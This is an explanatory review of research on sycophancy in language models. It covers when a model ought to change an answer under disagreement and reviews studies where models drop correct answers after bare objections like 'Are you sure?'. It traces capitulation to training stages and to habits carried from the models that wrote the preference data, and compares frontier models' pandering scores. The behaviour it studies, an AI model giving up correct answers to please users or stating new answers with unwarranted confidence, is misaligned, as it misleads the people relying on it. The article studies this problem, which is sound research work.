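Whether a model should change its answer when someone disagrees depends on how likely each of them is to be right. Suppose a model is 80% sure of one of two answers, and a source that is right 70% of the time chooses the other. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model's answer is right becomes

(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

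The model should therefore become less sure but keep its answer, assuming it is right 80% of the time when it is 80% sure. If it is right only 60% of the time, the chance that its answer is right after the objection falls to 39%, and it should switch. So an overconfident model can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still keep answers it should give up.

An objection that names no alternative, such as "Are you sure?", gives a model less reason to switch. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, and users object twice as often to wrong answers as to right ones. After an objection, the leading option falls to 43% and the runner-up rises to 29%. The model's answer is now more likely to be wrong than right, but it is still the best option, so the model should keep it and add a hedge. Switching makes sense only if users object more than three times as often to wrong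 answers as to right ones, because the leading option started three times as likely as the runner-up.

### Seeing one's own answer

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change...* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) compared models with this standard. Most of its results concern Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. Gemma answered 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. It then read that another model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had given the same answer or the opposite one, or it saw no answer from that model. The researchers had invented this adviser, so they could set its answers and accuracy.

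In half of the trials, the researchers also showed Gemma its first answer. In the other half, they replaced it with "xx". They measured confidence from token probabilities, adjusted to match Gemma's accuracy more closely.

Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when it could see it and in 32.5% when it couldn't. These averages include trials in which nobody disagreed, which the table separates. (The figure of 12% follows from the others.)

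| Adviser's answer | Changed answer, first answer hidden / shown | Final confidence in first answer, compared with Bayes' rule, hidden / shown |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | about 12% / 0% | 0 / +21 points |
| Same as Gemma's | near 0% / 0% | +5 / +9 points |
| Opposite | 85% / 39% | −30 / +9 points |

Gemma gave too much weight to disagreement. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule warranted, while supporting advice changed it 1.1 times as much. In the opening example, confidence should fall from 80% to 63%. A fall 2.58 times as large would take it to 37%, so the model would wrongly switch answers.

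When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, it followed even weak advisers too readily. A model should follow an adviser who is right 70% of the time only if it is less than 70% sure of its own answer, but Gemma usually followed such an adviser unless it was at least 96% sure. It should never follow an adviser who does no better than chance, but it usually followed one when it was less than 77% sure.

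Gemma became more confident in its first answer when it could see that answer. After accounting for this gain, Kumaran and colleagues found that opposing advice still had about twice the effect it should have had. The gain more than offset the excess effect of the advice, so Gemma ended up nine points too confident in its first answer. A chatbot can normally see its earlier answers too, because they are part of the conversation.

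The extra confidence appeared only when the visible answer was presented as Gemma's own. When the researchers attributed the answer to another model, Gemma changed it about equally often whether it was visible (33%) or hidden (31%). Gemma also wasn't just copying the visible answer. In an easy task about which of two numbers was even, it changed its answer 8.8% of the time when shown its own correct answer, but 74.5% when the researchers replaced that answer with a wrong one. GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons before answering, also kept visible answers more often than hidden ones.

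Kumaran and colleagues suggest that preference training may have made models too deferential, but their results don't fully fit this explanation. The adviser was presented as another model, not a user whose approval was at stake. General deference would also tend to make models overweight supporting advice, but they did so only slightly. Kumaran and colleagues therefore propose testing models without this training.

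### Firmness and push

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison with a different task. They tested 13 checkpoints (saved versions of models), each with seven or eight billion parameters, from five lineages: OLMo-2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Each lineage begins with a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Developers then usually apply supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to imitate example responses, followed by preference training. Tülu 3 starts from the Llama 3.1 base model.

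The models answered multiple-choice questions from four collections, with and without a suggested answer. Yao and colleagues measured firmness on a logarithmic scale:

firmness = ln(probability of the model's answer ÷ probability of the suggested answer)

push = firmness before the suggestion − firmness after it

A model adopts the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as its firmness. In the opening section's example, a model gave Canberra a probability of 0.55 and Sydney 0.40, so its firmness was 0.32. A model that gave them 0.95 and 0.02 would have a firmness of 3.86. If a user suggests Sydney and this gives both models the same push of 2, only the first model switches.

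Under Bayes' rule, with two options, an objection from a source that is right 70% of the time should lower the log-odds of the model's answer by ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or 0.85, however confident the model is. A firm answer should survive the objection because it starts with higher log-odds.

Post-training multiplied the models' typical firmness by about two to 20, depending on the lineage and the questions. But accuracy changed by only a few percentage points on three of the four question collections, and by up to 17 points on the other. On MMLU exam questions, the released models typically gave their chosen answers a probability between 0.89 and 1.0, although they answered only 57–71% of the questions correctly.

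When a question included a wrong suggestion in the form "I think the answer is B", post-trained models switched to it on 12–52% of the questions they had answered correctly without it. They switched less often than their base models because they had favored their original answers by a wider margin, though the suggestion shifted them at least as much. Counting only changed answers would therefore make it look as if post-training had made models more resistant to influence. The wider margin would also make their wrong answers harder to correct.

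Merely mentioning an option accounted for much of the push. Telling models "One of the listed options is B" makes no claim about the answer, but it moved them at least half as far as a professor's statement that the answer was B. Base models already gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who was nearly always wrong. Post-training largely preserved their ranking of sources, and across ten comparisons between kinds of suggestion, base models and their released versions matched in 196 of 200 cases. This kind of deference therefore begins before anyone trains a model to please people.

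### When the objection comes after the answer

Yao and colleagues also let each model answer and then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." They could measure the effect in only three base models, because the OLMo-2 base model stopped answering with a letter. On MMLU, these three dropped no more than 20% of their correct answers at nearly every level of firmness, and almost none of those they held most firmly.

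The released models dropped more than half of the right answers they held least firmly, and Llama 3.1 dropped nearly all of them. They still dropped between 6% and 52% of the fifth they held most firmly. Every post-trained checkpoint gave way more often than its base model, although base models also gave way more readily on a set of two-option questions.

Naming an alternative had a larger effect. When a user replied "I think the answer is B" after the model had answered, post-trained models changed their answers on 61–100% of the questions they had got right. The same sentence changed only 12–52% of answers when the user included it with the question.

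A later objection could reasonably count for more because the user has seen the model's answer and still disagrees, though this should matter less when the answer is firm. For several models, firmness made almost no difference. All the post-trained OLMo-2 checkpoints gave up every one of their firmest right answers, and the released Llama 3.1 and Mistral models gave up nearly all of theirs. The released Qwen2.5, by contrast, gave up nearly all of its least firm answers but only about a quarter of its firmest ones.

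The released Llama 3.1's typical lead on MMLU was more than 5 on the logarithmic scale, or about 150 to 1. If that lead were accurate, a bare objection would justify switching only if users were about 150 times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one. But the model got a third of these questions wrong, so its lead was too large, and users' objections deserved more weight than its probabilities implied. Still, treating firmly and loosely held answers alike would make sense only if firmness were unrelated to whether an answer was right.

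Other tests reviewed by Yao and colleagues found similar behaviour in larger chat models. A simple challenge led models to drop between 10% and 80% of their correct answers, depending on the model and the wording. In a 2023 test by Wang, Yue and Sun, ChatGPT gave way to invalid and often absurd criticism on 22% to more than 70% of the problems it had solved. Kim and Khashabi found that a rebuttal swayed models more when it came as a user's reply than when the models compared the two positions side by side. The conversation itself therefore seems to add pressure beyond the strength of the argument.

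### Is human approval the cause?

If models learned to capitulate because raters preferred it, capitulation should appear or increase during preference training. Yao and colleagues found that it was already present after supervised fine-tuning, before preference training began. Preference training then increased capitulation in OLMo-2 but reduced it in Tülu 3.

These results count against the simplest version of the approval explanation. A less direct version is still possible, because the people or models that wrote the example responses may have favoured polite agreement. A model could also learn from such examples that a user's complaint usually comes before a correction, as it often does in real conversations.

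Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, traced capitulation in OLMo 3 to a more surprising cause, preference training. After models answered MMLU questions correctly, they challenged them with 11 objections ranging from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." The model gave way 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after preference training. Later training on checkable answers made little difference.

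The preference data did not obviously reward giving way to users. Only 11 of roughly 260,000 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and in those the user was usually asking the model to add something it had missed. Preferred responses agreed with users no more often than rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a user's false claim, that response was preferred only 10.6% of the time. The training therefore mostly rewarded correcting users' mistakes, but the model still became more likely to give up its own correct answers.

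Blank and colleagues traced the effect to the models that wrote the responses. In about half the examples, the preferred response came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model gave way 22.5 times as often as the smaller one in the objection test. Preference training makes a model more like the model that wrote the preferred responses and less like the one that wrote the rejected ones, apparently even in habits that the responses don't visibly display.

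The strongest evidence for this comes from swapping which writer's responses were preferred. When Blank and colleagues trained a model on only these examples, with the smaller model's responses labeled as rejected, it gave way 35% of the time. When they reversed the labels, the rate was 0.6%. Across 15 models trained on responses from different pairs of writers, the difference in how often the two writers gave way explained about three quarters of the variation in how often the trained models did.

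Many training examples each contributed a little to the tendency to give way. Removing the 60,000 that seemed most responsible did not reduce capitulation, and a model needed at least 75,000 examples to show the full effect. A developer reading the examples one by one would probably find nothing to remove.

The same explanation may account for Tülu 3. Blank and colleagues also found that its official preference training, which used responses from a varied pool of models, slightly reduced capitulation. When they replaced those responses with ones from the two Qwen models, capitulation more than doubled, so the source of the responses matters more than the stage of training.

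This differs from the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe, in which training amplifies raters' preference for agreement. In OLMo 3, the preference labels came from another language model's judgements or from the size of the model that wrote each response, and the preferred responses were no more agreeable than the rejected ones. Human approval could still have contributed indirectly, if Qwen3-32B had learned to capitulate from it. Some of the measured capitulation may also be obedience, because several objections included an order for the model to correct itself.

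### Why other studies place the origin elsewhere

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases...* that post-training largely creates the tendency to give way, even to suggestions in a single prompt. They tested base and post-trained models from five families with misleading cues such as a user's suggested answer, irrelevant facts or examples with wrong answers. In four families, the base model switched from a right answer to the suggested one on less than 4% as many questions as the post-trained model did. The Llama 3.1 base model switched 11 times and the post-trained version about 5,950 times. In the fifth family, Qwen2.5, the base model switched more times than the post-trained one.

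This appears to contradict Yao and colleagues, who tested several of the same models and found that base models switched more often in a single prompt. Part of the difference may arise because Gupta and colleagues compared numbers of switches, not rates, and counted a switch only if the model had answered correctly without the cue. A base model that struggled with the question format would have few correct answers, so few of its switches could count. Gupta and colleagues also used more varied cues. They left out the "Are you sure?" test, so their results don't show whether base models give way in conversation.

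Gupta and colleagues also looked for the influence of these cues in the models' internal activity. It was only about a third to a fifth as strong in base models as in post-trained models. Yao and colleagues measured answer probabilities instead and found that base models clearly responded to suggestions. The two methods may detect different stages of the same process.

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, tested smaller base models, with three to four billion parameters. According to Yao and colleagues, these models abandoned their answers about half the time under a bare challenge, far more often than the larger base models did. The difference could be due to size, or to how each group got base models to hold a conversation, which they were never trained to do.

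De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, got a better view of the effect of size by testing 56 open models from 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. They separated a model's initial preference for the truth from its sensitivity to pressure, much as Yao and colleagues separated firmness from push. Post-training mainly increased the initial preference for the truth. It could still make small models easier to mislead, but it usually made large ones harder to mislead. All of the tests used single prompts, so they support the finding about firmness but don't show whether a model gives way after it has answered.

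Their results also suggest that models respond to a user's confidence much as people respond to an advisor's. When users endorsed a wrong answer, the models switched 17% of the time if the users said they were very unsure and 47% if they said they were very sure. The models switched 55% of the time when a claim was attributed to an expert and 46% when it was attributed to a random person. Social details that didn't endorse any particular answer, such as the user being a professor, changed the models' answers less than 1% of the time.

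Researchers disagree about what earlier conversation tests found. According to Yao and colleagues, Hong and colleagues' 2025 tests of 17 models showed that post-training amplified sycophancy. De Marez and colleagues say the same tests found no clear effect in the three model families with both base and post-trained versions. Both descriptions could be accurate if the overall pattern did not hold within each family.

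### How sure are models of their new answers?

A user may be worse off if a model that gives way also sounds sure of its new answer. Preference training might encourage both giving way and overconfidence. To show that the two occur together, researchers need to measure how confidently a model states its new answer and compare this with how often that answer is right.

The experiments on objections provide only indirect evidence, because they gave models little chance to express uncertainty. Gemma had to reply with "My final answer is" and a letter, Yao and colleagues recorded a single letter, and Blank and colleagues instructed models to give a "decisive and singular answer". These formats can't show whether a model normally hedges when it changes its answer.

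Kumaran and colleagues' probabilities are the closest substitute. With two options, lower confidence in one answer means equally higher confidence in the other. When Gemma's first answer was hidden and the adviser disagreed, its final confidence was on average 30 points too low in that answer and so 30 points too high in the opposite one. Gemma switched in 85% of these trials, so it was probably overconfident in many of its new answers. But when its first answer was visible, as in ordinary conversation, its confidence in the opposite answer was on average nine points too low. That average includes the 61% of trials in which Gemma didn't switch, so it doesn't measure how sure Gemma was when it did.

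A model that states high confidence in an answer may still change it when a user objects. According to De Marez and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues found that GPT-4 switched answers even when its stated confidence in the original answer was 98.9%.

Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, tracked models' stated confidence over five turns in which the user never objected and only asked follow-up questions such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?" These questions lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence by about three percentage points. The changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were under one point and not statistically significant. With only 15 questions per model, the study is weak evidence even about neutral conversations.

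Even so, a model could plausibly give way to an objection and sound confident in its new answer, since reward models penalise hedges and the training that makes it give way could also teach it to state that answer plainly. A direct test would let models write freely, record their wording and stated confidence before and after an objection, and ask the same question in a new conversation. If a model gave the new answer a 20% chance in the new conversation but a 90% chance after the objection, it would have adopted the wrong answer with unwarranted confidence.

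### Frontier models in 2026

Companies now offer much larger models than those Yao and colleagues tested, and the most recent comparisons suggest that these models differ greatly in how far they follow users. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) tested 18 models on 349 claims, such as whether daily social media use makes teenagers more anxious. They wrote prompts in which users seemed to believe or doubt each claim without offering new evidence. Other language models then estimated how much confidence each user and each reply expressed.

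The score is the slope of the model's expressed confidence against the user's on a log-odds scale, multiplied by 100. Suppose a model would otherwise be neutral about a claim, and one user seems to think it is 20% likely and another 80%. With a score of 7, the model's replies would express about 48% and 52% confidence. A score of 28 would give 40% and 60%, and a score of 70 would give about 28% and 72%.

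| Model | When the user asks about a claim | When the user assigns a task based on it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |

Every model followed the user more when it had a task to complete. In one case, a user asked for signs that included an exaggerated number in a health claim. Grok 4.6 repeated the number, while Claude Fable 5 wrote the signs with a corrected one. Botas and colleagues counted only tasks in which accuracy clearly mattered and excluded requests such as talking points for one side of a debate.

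The ranking is more reliable than the exact scores. In ordinary conversation, every model scored between 8 and 22 points higher on the prompts written by GPT-5.4-mini than on those written by Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Fable 5's score of 1 is an average over these prompts, so a different set could have produced a noticeably higher or lower score.

*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) tested six models on contested questions and found that most followed the user's lead, more so when the user sounded certain. Telling the models not to be sycophantic helped some and made others worse. A longer prompt, which asked the model to consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, brought most models' sycophancy scores close to zero.

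In both studies, the user gave an opinion in the first message. Yao and colleagues found that some models resisted a suggestion in the first message but gave way when the same sentence came after their answer. A low score in the two studies therefore doesn't show that a frontier model would defend a right answer when a user objects.

### When holding firm is the mistake

Developers could reduce capitulation by training models never to change their answers, but this would also stop users from correcting them. Suppose a model answers half of its questions with high confidence and gets 95% of those right, but gets only 65% of the rest right, while a user gets 70% right in both groups. The model will be right 80% of the time if it always keeps its answer, 70% if it always adopts the user's, and 82.5% if it gives way only when its confidence is low.

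Bhalla and Gligorić found a case of overcorrection. On debate questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 already leaned slightly against users' suggestions, and the longer prompt lowered its average score further, from −0.06 to about −0.23. On their scale, −0.23 means that the model answered "yes" only about 59% as often when the user suggested "yes" as when the user suggested "no". Users' opinions were therefore still influencing the model's answers.

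This differs from rejecting a valid correction, because the users gave no evidence and the questions had no agreed answers. Bhalla and Gligorić report that their method did not make models less responsive to genuine evidence. Botas and colleagues warn that a model with unreasonably rigid views could do well on their test, because none of the prompts offer new evidence that should change the model's reply.

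To detect both mistakes, a test would have to challenge wrong answers as well as right ones and offer good evidence as well as bare objections. A model that kept 95% of its right answers under pressure would look reliable, unless it also kept 95% of its wrong answers after a user cited a good source. Yao and colleagues' main conversation results count only the right answers that a model abandoned, so they can't distinguish these two kinds of model.

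The results from Yao and colleagues may also not apply to models that reason before answering. A model that works through a problem again after an objection might find that its original answer was right, or it might construct a convincing argument for the user's wrong one. Hong and colleagues found more resistance in larger models and in those trained to reason, according to Yao and colleagues, whose own conversations stopped after one objection to a single-letter answer. In their tests of models with up to 72 billion parameters, post-training still increased firmness, and suggestions swayed large models about as much as small ones. Those tests did not include objections after the model had answered, the condition in which the smaller models gave way most.
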